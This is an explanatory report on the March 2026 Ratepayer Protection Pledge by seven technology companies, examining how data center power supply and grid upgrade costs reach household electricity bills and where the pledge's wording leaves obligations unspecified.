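# The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026: what seven technology companies promised and what the text leaves unspecified

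## What was signed on March 4, 2026, and how power costs reach household bills

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a short list of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on March 4, 2026. The companies agreed to pay for the power plants, wires and other grid equipment that their data centers need, so that other people would not pay for them through their electricity bills. A data center is a building full of computers that store data, run online services and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility's regulated electricity rates, including households and factories.

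Electricity prices had become a political problem by then. In *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*, Boak and Daly (2026) reported that prices had risen 6.3% over the previous year, and described anger over them as a key factor in Democratic election wins in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. The companies have disputed from the start how much of the rise data centers caused.

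### From the senators' inquiry to the signing

On December 15, 2025, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, asking for answers by January 12. They argued that utilities were spending billions on plants and lines for data centers and recovering the money from all their customers (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role*, 2025). Only the first four companies later signed the pledge, along with OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

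The replies came between January 12 and 16, and their wording differs. Google (2026) committed to paying for all the electricity it uses and to "contributing to other costs associated with growth", and wrote that it covers new infrastructure "directly attributable" to that growth. Amazon wrote that it pays the full cost of its electricity and has accepted minimum charges and contracts of ten years or more. Meta endorsed the principle that every customer should pay its full cost of service, but wanted regulators to group customers by how they use energy rather than by industry. Microsoft backed a separate class of rates for very large customers, like the one under consideration in Wisconsin.

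The senators published the letters on January 22 and raised objections in *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They objected that paying an electricity bill is different from paying for the grid upgrades behind it. They added that a separate rate class does not protect residents if the company abandons the data center, unless the contract has other safeguards. The companies also had not disclosed the rates they pay.

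Meanwhile, President Trump posted on January 12 that technology companies must "pay their own way" and promised an announcement from Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026). The next day, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promised that it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates "high enough to cover the electricity costs for our datacenters" and would keep paying for the transmission and substation improvements its expansion requires. On January 20, OpenAI promised in *Stargate Community*, a plan for the sites of its Stargate data center program, to pay its own way on energy so that its operations would not raise local prices.

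Between those two announcements, on January 16, the administration and a group of northeastern governors asked PJM to hold an emergency power auction. PJM operates the grid and wholesale electricity market in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. According to Nilsen's *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs*, the auction was meant to tie large technology companies to 15-year contracts for the power their data centers will need. The companies may not have seen this as a burden. Ma and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump says he’ll make tech firms pay for power. They’d love to* that tech companies had been trying to secure power from every source they could find.

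Trump announced the pledge in the State of the Union address on February 24, describing it more narrowly than the text that followed. He told Congress that companies would "provide for their own power needs" and could build power plants "as part of their factory", as quoted in WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*. He repeated the idea at the signing eight days later, saying, "They're not going to be taking from the grid," according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). But two of the five commitments the companies signed concern grid upgrades and utility rates, and these commitments make sense only for data centers that take power from the grid.

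### Five commitments in three documents

The text itself, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, has five numbered commitments. Reduced to a line each, they are:

1. Build, bring or buy the new power supply that the companies' new demand requires, and pay its full cost.
2. Pay for the new wires, substations and other delivery upgrades that their data centers require.
3. Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not the data centers use the power.
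4. Hire locally and set up training programs in the places where they build.
5. Work with grid operators on reliability and, whenever possible, offer backup generators when power is scarce.

The White House issued two other documents on the same day. Presidential Proclamation 11014, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), announces the pledge as national policy. The second document is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The pledge and these two documents describe the same commitments in different words.

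| | Pledge | Proclamation | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Names none | "Seven leading technology companies", without names | Names all seven |
| Effect on bills | Companies "agree to protect American consumers from price hikes", "including by" the five steps | Companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs | Companies keep the costs of power supply and upgrades from passing to households |
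| Power supply | Enough for their "new energy demands", from "new or otherwise additive power plants" | Enough for "their energy demands" | "New generation resources", with no stated amount |
| Backup generators | Available "whenever possible" | No mention | Available, without "whenever possible" |

The largest difference concerns bills. A guarantee that household costs will not increase is a promise about a result, so a company would break it if its data centers pushed household bills up, even if it had taken all five steps. Under the pledge, the same company could argue that it agreed to protect consumers by certain means and used them. That argument could be challenged, because "including by" suggests that the five steps are only part of what protecting consumers requires. The sentence can be read either way, and nothing else in the text settles it. The phrase "no matter what" does appear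 in the introduction, but it is part of the president's call for companies to pay their full costs, not part of what they agree to do.

The signatories' statements were closer in language to the pledge than to the proclamation. The White House collected them in *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. None of them contains the word "guarantee", although OpenAI repeated its aim of not raising local residents' bills, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke of ensuring that data centers "don't contribute to higher electricity prices". Amazon's representative, Matt Garman, called the commitments a baseline.

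Under the pledge, a company must find supply for its "new" energy demands, which seems to leave out the data centers it was already running. The proclamation omits the word "new." Trump ended the proclamation with two numbered clauses. In one, he declared that the pledge's commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States," and in the other, he recorded that seven companies had accepted its terms. He instructed no agency to act in either clause. More companies joined in July 2026, so the fact sheet lists only the original signatories.

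### How a household bill is built

An electricity bill covers generation (power plants and their fuel), transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power long distances and the large substations that connect them), and distribution (the local poles, wires and transformers that deliver it to homes). A privately owned utility also earns a return on the money it has invested. This return rarely appears as a separate line on the bill because it is included in the charges for the equipment the utility owns.

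Regulators usually work out how much such a utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement, with a formula of this kind:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the investment the utility has made and not yet recovered. Depreciation is the part of it that customers pay back each year. Fuel is an operating cost that utilities generally pass through without a profit, so they earn their return on what they build.

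In a hypothetical case, a utility spends $100 million on a substation, recovers the money evenly over 40 years, and earns a 7% return on the balance not yet recovered. In the first year, customers owe $2.5 million in depreciation and $7 million in return, or $9.5 million before taxes and upkeep. If 500,000 customers share that equally, each pays $19 for the year. The charge falls as the balance shrinks. In year 21, half of the $100 million remains, so the return is $3.5 million and each customer pays $12.

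Now suppose the utility built the substation for one data center. If the data center pays rates that bring in $9.5 million a year above the other costs of serving it, the other customers' bills don't change. If it brings in only $6 million, the remaining $3.5 million falls on the 500,000 customers, at $7 each. If it brings in $12 million, the extra $2.5 million can lower their bills by $5 each. The companies described this last case in January when they told the senators that large customers can make power cheaper for everybody by helping pay for a grid whose costs are mostly fixed. Google cited research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which average retail prices fell in states with faster growth in electricity use. That outcome is possible, but it depends on what the data center pays and what it costs to serve.

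It also depends on the data center staying open. If it closes after five years, $87.5 million of the substation's cost will still be unrecovered, and the utility will normally try to recover it from its remaining customers. This unrecovered amount is called a stranded cost. The pledge's commitment to pay "whether they use the electricity or not" addresses this risk, which the senators had raised in January.

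After a regulator sets the total, it divides that amount among groups of customers such as households, shops and factories, a step called cost allocation. Two utilities with identical costs can send households quite different bills because their regulators divided the total differently, so "paying the full cost" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen an allocation method.

### Who sets each part

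A state utility commission is the main regulator for most privately owned utilities. The utility proposes retail rates, and the commission approves, changes or rejects them after a proceeding. How much the commission controls depends on how the state has organized the industry. Across much of the Southeast and the West, one company owns both the power plants and the wires, and the commission regulates nearly all of what it charges for both. In states such as Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where utilities have largely given up their plants, the commission regulates local delivery and a wholesale market sets the price of the power.

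The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. It approves the charges for using much of the high-voltage network, which utilities collect through retail bills. In the large regional markets, FERC approves the auction rules, and the bids set the price of power. PJM runs separate auctions for energy and for capacity, in which power plants are paid to be available when demand peaks. Households pay for both. Most of Texas has its own grid and falls outside FERC's authority over rates.

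Most public and cooperative utilities set their own retail rates without a state commission's approval, though some states regulate cooperatives. A city-owned utility usually answers to a city council or an appointed board, and a rural cooperative answers to a board its members elect. These utilities have no shareholders to pay, but they borrow to build, and their customers repay the loans.

The White House does not set any part of the electricity bill, and a signatory cannot decide on its own to pay more. A utility has to offer the terms, and in most places a regulator has to approve them. Microsoft's plan accurately described the company as asking utilities and commissions for higher rates. Four FERC commissioners were in the audience on March 4, but the state commissions and local boards that would have to carry out much of the pledge were not parties to it.

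### Three routes into other people's bills

A data center can raise other customers' bills by creating a need for new power plants. When a utility builds a plant to meet the added demand, the cost enters the rate base, and customers repay it over decades, plus a return for the utility. The senators cited Indiana Michigan Power, which expected to spend $17 billion on new plants to meet data center demand in its region. The effect on bills is most direct where the utility owns its power plants.

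The same accounting applies to new wires. Some equipment, such as a dedicated substation, serves a single site, so it is fairly easy to say who should pay for it. A data center may also require a network upgrade, meaning reinforcement of the shared grid farther away. Because other customers also use that equipment, its cost is much easier to spread among them.

Higher market prices can raise household bills even if no utility builds anything. Where utilities buy power at auction, a large new buyer competes for the same supply, and the price can rise for everyone in the market. Nilsen attributed sharp bill increases in Maryland, Virginia, New Jersey and the District of Columbia to a boom in data centers combined with too little new power to supply them. The pledge explicitly covers plants and wires but does not mention market prices, although new supply under the first commitment could hold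 them down if it arrives in time. A utility can bill a company for a substation, but nobody bills a data center for the extra money that millions of customers pay to the owners of existing power plants when the market price rises.

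## The promise to supply new power

The first commitment is meant to keep data centers from competing with other customers for the output of existing plants. In the White House text, companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation and electricity "needed to satisfy their new energy demands". They also promise to pay the full cost, "whether by building, or buying from, new or otherwise additive power plants", and to add capacity for the wider public "where possible".

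### Building a plant is only one option

Press accounts often described this commitment as stricter than it was. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) named the whole agreement after the president's idea of self-supply in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*. Broadband Breakfast's *President Trump Issues ‘Rate Payer Protection Pledge’ Proclamation* (2026) said companies would have to "provide their own on site energy".

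Neither the pledge nor the White House fact sheet limits where a new plant can be. A company that signs a contract with a new wind farm a hundred miles away has bought from a new plant. The meaning of "bring" is less clear, because the rest of the sentence mentions only building and buying. The word probably comes from "bring your own generation", the power industry's phrase for a large customer that arranges new supply to go with its new demand.

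On-site generation, meaning a power plant at the data center that serves it directly, is nevertheless spreading quickly. In November 2026, Texas regulators permitted 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts (MW) at a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). Data centers in Texas now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, though a permit does not guarantee that a plant will be built.

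Google has used more than one approach to supplying new power, and the pledge allows either of the two described here. It is pairing a new data center in the Texas Panhandle with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*). In October it signed a contract with Constellation, the largest operator of US nuclear plants, that will add 890 MW through equipment upgrades at existing reactors (Canary Media, *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*).

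### What makes supply additive

The pledge uses the word "additive" without defining it. Generation is usually considered additive if it would not have been available without the buyer's commitment. People who assess corporate purchases of renewable energy call this "additionality", and they have trouble establishing it because they must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

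In the phrase "new or otherwise additive," the word "otherwise" implies that an old plant can qualify if the deal somehow produces more supply. It also implies that a new plant counts as additive simply because it is new, which is generous. Suppose a developer has financed a gas plant and built half of it when a signatory agrees to buy the output. The plant is new, but its power would have reached the grid anyway.

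The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that contracts with projects under construction, nuclear restarts and new gas plants "may all arguably qualify" under the pledge. A project already under construction would often fail the ordinary definition, but it probably meets the pledge's wording.

### Three ways to match supply with demand

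A plant can be additive and still produce its power at the wrong time. Take a data center that uses a constant 1,000 MW. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a terawatt-hour being one million megawatt-hours (MWh):

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

Its owner pays for 4,000 MW of new solar panels with a capacity factor of 25%, which means that their average output over the year is a quarter of their maximum:

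4,000 MW × 25% × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

The new supply equals the new demand if the owner compares only the yearly totals, an approach called annual matching. Technology companies have usually done something similar. According to Microgrid Knowledge's *Big Tech Firms Commit to Power AI Growth*, they offset their consumption indirectly through renewable energy and utility contracts, without investing directly in dedicated power.

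Hourly matching is stricter, because surplus power at noon cannot make up for a shortage at midnight. The matched share is:

hourly match = sum over all hours of the smaller of supply and demand ÷ total demand

Suppose, for simplicity, that the panels produce a steady 3,000 MW for eight hours each day and nothing for the other sixteen. They produce 24,000 MWh a day, which equals the data center's daily use. But the data center can use only 8,000 MWh of that while the sun is out. It sends the other 16,000 MWh to the grid and draws the same amount from other power plants after dark. Its annual match is 100% and its hourly match is 33%.

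Peak coverage concerns the few hours when the grid has the least power to spare. If those hours fall before sunrise on a winter morning, the data center adds 1,000 MW to demand while its solar panels supply nothing. Grid operators also keep a reserve in case plants fail. With an illustrative reserve of 15%, they need 1,150 MW of dependable capacity to serve this customer, so a company that provides 1,000 MW leaves others to supply the remaining 150 MW.

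The table compares four ways to supply power to the same data center. It assumes that all days are alike, that batteries lose no energy and that gas plants never break down.

| New supply | Annual match | Hourly match | Output at a peak after dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 MW of solar | 100% | 33% | 0 MW |
| 4,000 MW of solar, with batteries holding 16,000 MWh | 100% | 100% | 1,000 MW |
| 1,000 MW gas plant running 100 hours a year | 1% | 1% | 1,000 MW |
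| 1,000 MW gas plant running all year | 100% | 100% | 1,000 MW |

A gas plant that runs 100 hours a year covers all of the peak but supplies almost none of the energy. Solar without batteries supplies the energy but covers almost none of the peak. Unless the pledge specifies which measure applies, a company could choose whichever one its project meets.

The pledge does not clearly require new supply to match a data center's demand hour by hour. "Energy demands" could refer to a yearly total, because engineers use "energy" for power added up over time. But the companies promise the resources "needed to satisfy" those demands, and solar panels alone can't satisfy any demand at midnight. The stated purpose, to protect Americans "from higher prices", also favors the stricter reading, because a data center that matches its yearly use with solar power still buys from the same plants as everyone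 else after dark, and its demand at the peak can push up capacity prices.

The commitment also does not specify whether the new plant must be on the same grid as the data center. Most of Texas has its own grid with limited links to the rest of the country, so a solar farm there could generate as much electricity as a Virginia data center uses while adding almost nothing to Virginia's supply.

### Gas turbines at Southaven and Abilene

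Gas turbines are an easier case than solar because they can run at night. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has installed a disputed number of them in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW, without air permits (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that regulators' emails put the number at 59.

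Either way, the turbines add new supply, because xAI brought them in for its own data center. The 495 MW cited in the complaint would produce about 4.3 TWh a year at full output. While the turbines run, they also meet the hourly and peak tests for whatever part of the load they serve.

It is less certain how long the turbines will run. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that they didn't need permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. A data center needs power for many years, so xAI will have to replace the turbines if they leave on that schedule, and a replacement that comes from existing plants on the grid would not be additive. If they stay longer, they lose one of the two grounds for the exemption. Federal judge Debra M. Brown rejected the other ground in late October 2026, when she ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources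 and allowed the lawsuit to continue.

The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. It wants the court to order pollution controls and civil penalties. The pledge sets no environmental conditions, so unpermitted turbines could count as new supply, but relying on them would be risky because a court could restrict their use.

It is unclear whether the gas turbines at OpenAI's flagship data center in Abilene, Texas, are the site's main source of power. Thermal imagery from late March, published in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* (Simon, 2026), shows one of ten turbines running. If the turbines are the main source, they resemble the last row of the table. If they run mainly when grid power fails or is scarce, they resemble the row above it, and most of the site's energy comes from the Texas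 grid. The turbines would then belong under the pledge's fifth commitment, on backup generation, and OpenAI and its partners would need to find new supply elsewhere to meet the first.

A picture of one running turbine fits both possibilities, because operators also start backup turbines to test them. The campus's developer, Crusoe, often uses on-site generation alongside grid power, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026), but that is its general practice and may not apply at Abilene. The turbines' hours of operation would show how they are used there.

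### Power from a reactor that was already running

In June 2025, Talen Energy agreed to sell Amazon 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. That is roughly three-quarters of the plant's capacity of about 2,500 MW. Utility Dive reported that deliveries are to reach 840 to 1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW in 2032.

Amazon already had a data center campus beside the plant with a direct connection that could carry 300 MW. In November 2024, FERC rejected an agreement to expand that arrangement. Under the new contract, Susquehanna sends its power to the PJM grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, delivers the electricity. Talen expected to make the switch in spring 2026, after work on the transmission lines.

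A nuclear plant produces power day and night, so the contract does well on hourly matching and peak coverage if one considers only Amazon. But the reactors were already running and selling their output to other buyers in PJM. There is also little reason to think Amazon saved them from closure, since their licenses run to 2042 and 2044 and Talen reported an all-in cost of less than $24 per MWh for 2024. If Amazon's new data centers use 1,920 MW from Susquehanna, other customers have to get that much power from somewhere else.

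Joseph Bowring objects to such deals for that reason. He is president of Monitoring Analytics, which monitors PJM's markets for problems with competition. The company has warned that supplying data centers from existing plants could significantly affect those markets, and Bowring has called for a rule requiring new data centers to bring their own supply from new resources.

Talen and Amazon said they would explore building small reactors and pursue uprates (equipment changes that increase a reactor's output) "with the intent to add net-new energy to the PJM grid" (World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*). Talen came close to conceding that the 1,920 MW is not new by using the term "net-new" only for these projects. A defender of the deal could argue that steady income from Amazon makes the additions easier for Talen to finance, but that argument would be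 convincing only once Talen has added some power.

Amazon signed this contract nine months before the pledge, so it didn't break any promise. A signatory might now want to count a similar purchase toward its commitment, but it shouldn't be able to under the ordinary meaning of "new or otherwise additive".

### Reopening a reactor, or keeping one open

Microsoft's contract for the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania fits the promise to supply new power much better. The 835 MW reactor, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, shut down in 2019, and Constellation announced in 2024 that it would restart it to supply Microsoft. The plant is old, but its power is additive, and this is probably the kind of project that "otherwise" was meant to include. In a Constellation press release (2025), Microsoft's vice president for energy, Bobby Hollis, described the power as both new and returning, saying that the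 agreement brings "new, reliable, carbon-free electricity back to the PJM power grid".

As of September 2026, Constellation expected to restart the reactor in 2027, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had finished its environmental review (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)). The federal government has lent Constellation $1 billion for the project. The loan leaves taxpayers with some of the risk, but it does not obviously conflict with the promise to pay the "full cost", because Constellation has to repay it and it does not appear on anyone's electricity bill.

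How much Crane adds at peak times is harder to determine. PJM had warned that the upgrades needed to deliver all of the reactor's power might not be complete until after 2030. To avoid that delay, Constellation asked FERC for permission to use the grid rights of Eddystone, another of its plants, near Philadelphia. These rights let a plant count toward the capacity that PJM relies on when demand peaks. On June 1, 2026, FERC allowed Constellation to move 760 MW of these rights from two Eddystone units to Crane (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026)).

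The Eddystone units had been due to close in 2025, and the Department of Energy kept them open with a series of emergency orders. They can still generate power, but they can no longer sell capacity. This leaves two ways to count:

- Compared with a grid where Eddystone keeps its rights, Crane adds no more than 835 − 760 = 75 MW of recognized capacity.
- Compared with a grid where Eddystone had closed on schedule, it adds up to 835 MW.

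I would not conclude from this that Crane fails the test, because the reactor will still produce energy that nobody was getting before.

 The difference between 75 and 835 MW comes entirely from the choice of baseline, and the pledge does not have one.

The same problem arises when a contract keeps a plant open. On September 30, 2026, Amazon agreed to buy 690 MW linked to Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant in Maryland. Constellation will add 190 MW there between 2030 and 2032, and says that Amazon's commitment will also help it renew the plant's licenses, which expire in 2034 and 2036 (World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026)). Until the current licenses expire, only the added 190 MW, or 28% of what Amazon is buying, is clearly additive. After that, Amazon could argue that all 690 MW is additive because the plant would otherwise have closed.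 But Constellation had outlined plans for both the upgrades and the renewals in November 2025, ten months before Amazon signed, so it might have gone ahead without Amazon.

Meta's 2025 contract for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois depends even more on this argument. It adds only 30 MW of output, and Constellation presented its main benefit as keeping the reactor running for another two decades. If Clinton would otherwise have closed, Meta preserved a large supply of power. But to accept that power as additive, a regulator would need evidence of what the owner would have done without the contract, and the owner has an incentive to say that closure was likely.

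### More capacity for the public, "where possible"

If companies add only enough supply to match their new demand, other customers stay about where they were. To "lower electricity costs for consumers in the long term", as the pledge's introduction puts it, companies would have to add more than that. Their promise to add capacity that serves the broader public "where possible" therefore has some importance. Neither the proclamation nor the fact sheet mentions that promise.

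The promise has no amount or deadline, and "possible" could mean several things. Suppose a company needs 1,000 MW and could build a 1,200 MW plant for an extra $400 million. The larger plant is physically possible, and a company as rich as Google or Microsoft could afford it. The company might still say it isn't possible because it doesn't expect to recover the money, and nobody has the job of deciding whether that reason is good enough.

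An on-site plant with no grid connection can't supply power to the public, however large it is. A company that chose this design could say that public supply was impossible at that site, even though the company's own choice had ruled it out.

A company could also count the same power twice, once toward its annual match and once as a contribution to the public. The solar farm in the earlier example sends 16,000 MWh to the grid each day, but the data center takes the same amount back at night, and its owner has already used the daytime surplus to claim a 100% annual match. Only power beyond that match would increase the total supply available to others.

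### Who is allowed to sell the power

In many states, the law gives one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area, so a company cannot choose a new power plant and buy from it directly. A signatory there can ask the utility to build or buy new supply, as Meta did in Louisiana, or try to generate its own. It can also sign a financial contract with a plant elsewhere, which may help that plant get built but doesn't deliver its power to the data center.

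The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, considers these laws the main obstacle to the first commitment. Its *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection* calls for retail choice, which would let business customers buy from competing suppliers, and for allowing data centers to operate off the grid. The institute reasons that if a data center contracts directly with an independent power company, the cost and risk stay between the two of them. The plant never enters a utility's rate base, so other customers don't have to pay for it if the data center closes.

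They think that special utility rates for data centers offer weaker protection. Even when those rates cover the cost of a new plant, the utility's parent company still carries the risk on its balance sheet. If lenders become nervous, the utility pays more to borrow, and its other customers eventually share the expense. If a hypothetical utility with $10 billion of debt and one million customers saw its average interest rate rise by 0.2 percentage points, it would pay an extra $20 million a year, or $20 per customer, and customers' bills would not attribute that amount to data centers.

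Susquehanna shows both the appeal and the limit of this proposal. Pennsylvania has retail choice, so Talen can sell power directly to Amazon while PPL only delivers it. But Amazon bought from an existing plant. Retail choice makes it easier to buy new supply but doesn't require buyers to do so.

R Street would not see this as a failure. Its researchers call the promise to use only new supply an "overcompromise", because electricity law normally lets any customer contract with both old and new plants. They suggest that the companies accepted it to keep public permission to operate. Bowring takes nearly the opposite position. Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly developers can build. If high prices soon bring new plants, it matters little who buys from the old ones, but if new plants take many years, a large buyer that secures existing supply leaves everyone else paying scarcity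 prices in the meantime.

The utilities' response to the pledge does not address the case for retail choice. Drew Maloney, who leads the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for privately owned utilities, welcomed the pledge and said the industry had "built a strong record of working with the tech community on responsible agreements", Microgrid Knowledge reported. Maloney was defending negotiated contracts within the present system, and he did not explain why customers should have no alternative to them.

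A fuller defense is that utilities with a duty to serve everyone plan their plants decades ahead, and if their largest customers can leave for a cheaper supplier, the remaining customers have to cover the fixed costs. This argument is serious when a factory leaves after 30 years, but weaker for a data center that has not opened yet, because the utility has not built anything for it. The argument is somewhat stronger if the data center expects the utility to supply power whenever its chosen supplier fails.

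Many utilities with exclusive territories have since joined the pledge, including Alabama Power and Entergy, both on the White House list of supporters. Their support may make it easier for a data center to negotiate for new supply, but the data center still cannot buy from a competing supplier unless the state legislature changes the law.

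## The promise to pay for wires and substations

A data center that takes any power from the grid needs wires to carry it, no matter who owns the power plant. In the second commitment of the White House text, companies promise to pay for "all new power delivery infrastructure upgrades required to service their data centers". The promise includes "adequate network upgrade costs", so that these expenses "are not passed on to the ordinary household".

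The pledge doesn't define "required" or "adequate". This omission matters far more for a power line that serves half a state than for a substation that serves one campus.

### Who normally pays for which equipment

The easiest equipment to assign to a data center campus is its own connection, meaning the line to the existing grid and the substation that lowers the voltage for its buildings. According to *Connection Costs Loophole Costs Customers Over $4 Billion to Connect Data Centers*, a 2025 brief from the science advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, utilities usually charge an unusual new customer directly for its connection. But that practice developed on the local, low-voltage grid, where a typical data center once needed less than 10 MW. Campuses of 100 to 1,000 MW connect to the high-voltage transmission system, where utilities recover costs differently.

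A large campus can also require network upgrades, such as heavier wires on a shared line 20 miles away. When a utility in PJM plans this work locally, it adds the cost to the transmission rates for its zone, usually its service area, so every customer in the zone pays a share. Owners of new power plants, by contrast, have to pay for the upgrades their connections cause.

PJM plans the largest regional lines itself, often for several reasons at once. In December 2023, it approved $5 billion of projects because power plants were closing and data centers were growing quickly, mainly in Virginia. According to *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), PJM divided half the cost among utilities by their share of regional demand and the other half by a computer simulation of how much each utility would benefit. It assigned about half of the total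 cost to Virginia's utilities and about 10% to Maryland's.

State regulators then divided those amounts among customers. Maryland's three privately owned utilities assign an average of 66% of transmission costs to households, which suggests a household share of roughly $330 million:

$5 billion × 10% × 66% = $330 million

A signatory in Virginia could pay everything its own utility charges without reducing that figure, because PJM has already assigned this part of the cost to Maryland. Newer projects may follow a different formula. A 2026 FERC order "fundamentally restructures" how PJM assigns upgrade charges, according to *FERC Order May Alter PJM's Framework, Spur $1B In Refunds* (Bonnifield and Starobin, 2026).

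### When a data center "requires" an upgrade

One common test is whether the utility would have built the equipment without the data center. Staff at Virginia's utility commission applied this test in 2024 to a $23 million project for a large data center. They found that without the data center, the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time".

The words "at this time" show a weakness in the test. If the utility would have needed the same equipment ten years later anyway, the data center made it spend the money early, and the company could argue that it owes only the cost of buying the equipment ten years sooner.

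Who pays can also depend on who connects last. Suppose a line has room for another 500 MW. A 450 MW campus connects without an upgrade, so its owner pays for none. Two years later, new homes and shops add 60 MW, and the utility has to replace the line. The homes and shops triggered the work, although the campus used nine-tenths of the spare capacity. Since the companies promised to pay only for "new" upgrades, the campus's owner could say it owes nothing.

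Hartman and Chandler, the R Street researchers who favor retail choice, doubt that anyone can apply the "but for" test well to regional lines. A single line can benefit thousands or millions of customers, and calculating the exact benefit to each is impractical. They note that regulators gave up "but for" allocation for large projects about two decades ago. FERC instead requires charges that are "roughly commensurate" with benefits, and courts have upheld that standard.

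Hartman and Chandler call the second commitment fair but hard to carry out, partly because the cost has to be divided twice. FERC's rules assign it to utilities. Even if they assign the right amount to the right utility, a state regulator still has to assign that amount to the right data center.

### A $600 million upgrade

Suppose a 500 MW campus requires a $600 million upgrade and accounts for 5% of its zone's peak demand of 10,000 MW. Suppose also that households pay half of whatever the campus doesn't, which is close to the proportion Martin and Peskoe reported for Virginia. The table shows how much the campus would pay under different rules.

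| Rule | Campus pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| The campus pays for everything it triggers | $600 million | $0 |
| Customers pay in proportion to benefits, with 60% going to the campus | $360 million | $240 million |
| The campus pays its 5% share and the households' share | $315 million | $285 million, all from businesses |
| Customers pay by share of peak demand | $30 million | $570 million |
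| Customers pay by share of peak demand, and the campus cuts its use to 100 MW in the peak hour | $6.25 million | $593.75 million |

In the last row, the campus uses 100 MW and the other customers use 9,500 MW, so the campus's share falls to 100 ÷ 9,600, or about 1%. Martin and Peskoe warn that large users can lower their bills this way by predicting the peak hour and running their own generators. They add that cutting use at the peak can save everyone money if the utility then builds a smaller grid. In this example, though, the utility has already built for the full 500 MW.

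A company could argue that $315 million is "adequate" because households would pay nothing and the pledge mentions only the "ordinary household". But shops and factories would still owe $285 million, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to pay for "all" required upgrades. The $30 million share is not adequate under either reading, since households alone would pay $285 million.

These figures cover construction only. The utility's return would add $861 million on the same terms as the earlier substation example (40 years at 7%). Other customers would pay 95% of the combined total, or about $1.39 billion over the 40 years.

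### Evidence that other customers have been paying

In a brief for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Mike Jacobs examined grid connections, which should be the easiest equipment to charge to one customer. Utilities in PJM have to present their local transmission plans to an advisory committee, with a short description of the customer's demand, the proposed work and its cost. Jacobs identified the projects that served only to connect data centers and used their tracking numbers to find them in PJM's regional plan.

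Jacobs counted 130 such projects in seven states in 2024, with a combined cost of $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 of them, at $1.99 billion, and Ohio had 37, at $1.30 billion. The utilities described only six of the 130 as paid for by the customer.

One of the projects would connect a 300 MW customer in Maryland. In *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, Jacobs (2025) reproduced slides in which FirstEnergy, a utility, listed costs of $20.8 million and $14.6 million. Both amounts then appeared in the regional plan, so all the utility's customers pay them through their transmission rates. State regulators see these costs only as part of a total and can't tell which data center caused them. Jacobs wrote that spreading costs this way is legal but outdated.

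The review is good evidence of what utilities put into the shared pool but weaker evidence of what households finally pay, because data centers are customers too and pay part of the $4.36 billion. The numbers also come from the limited information that transmission owners reported about planned projects, according to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*.

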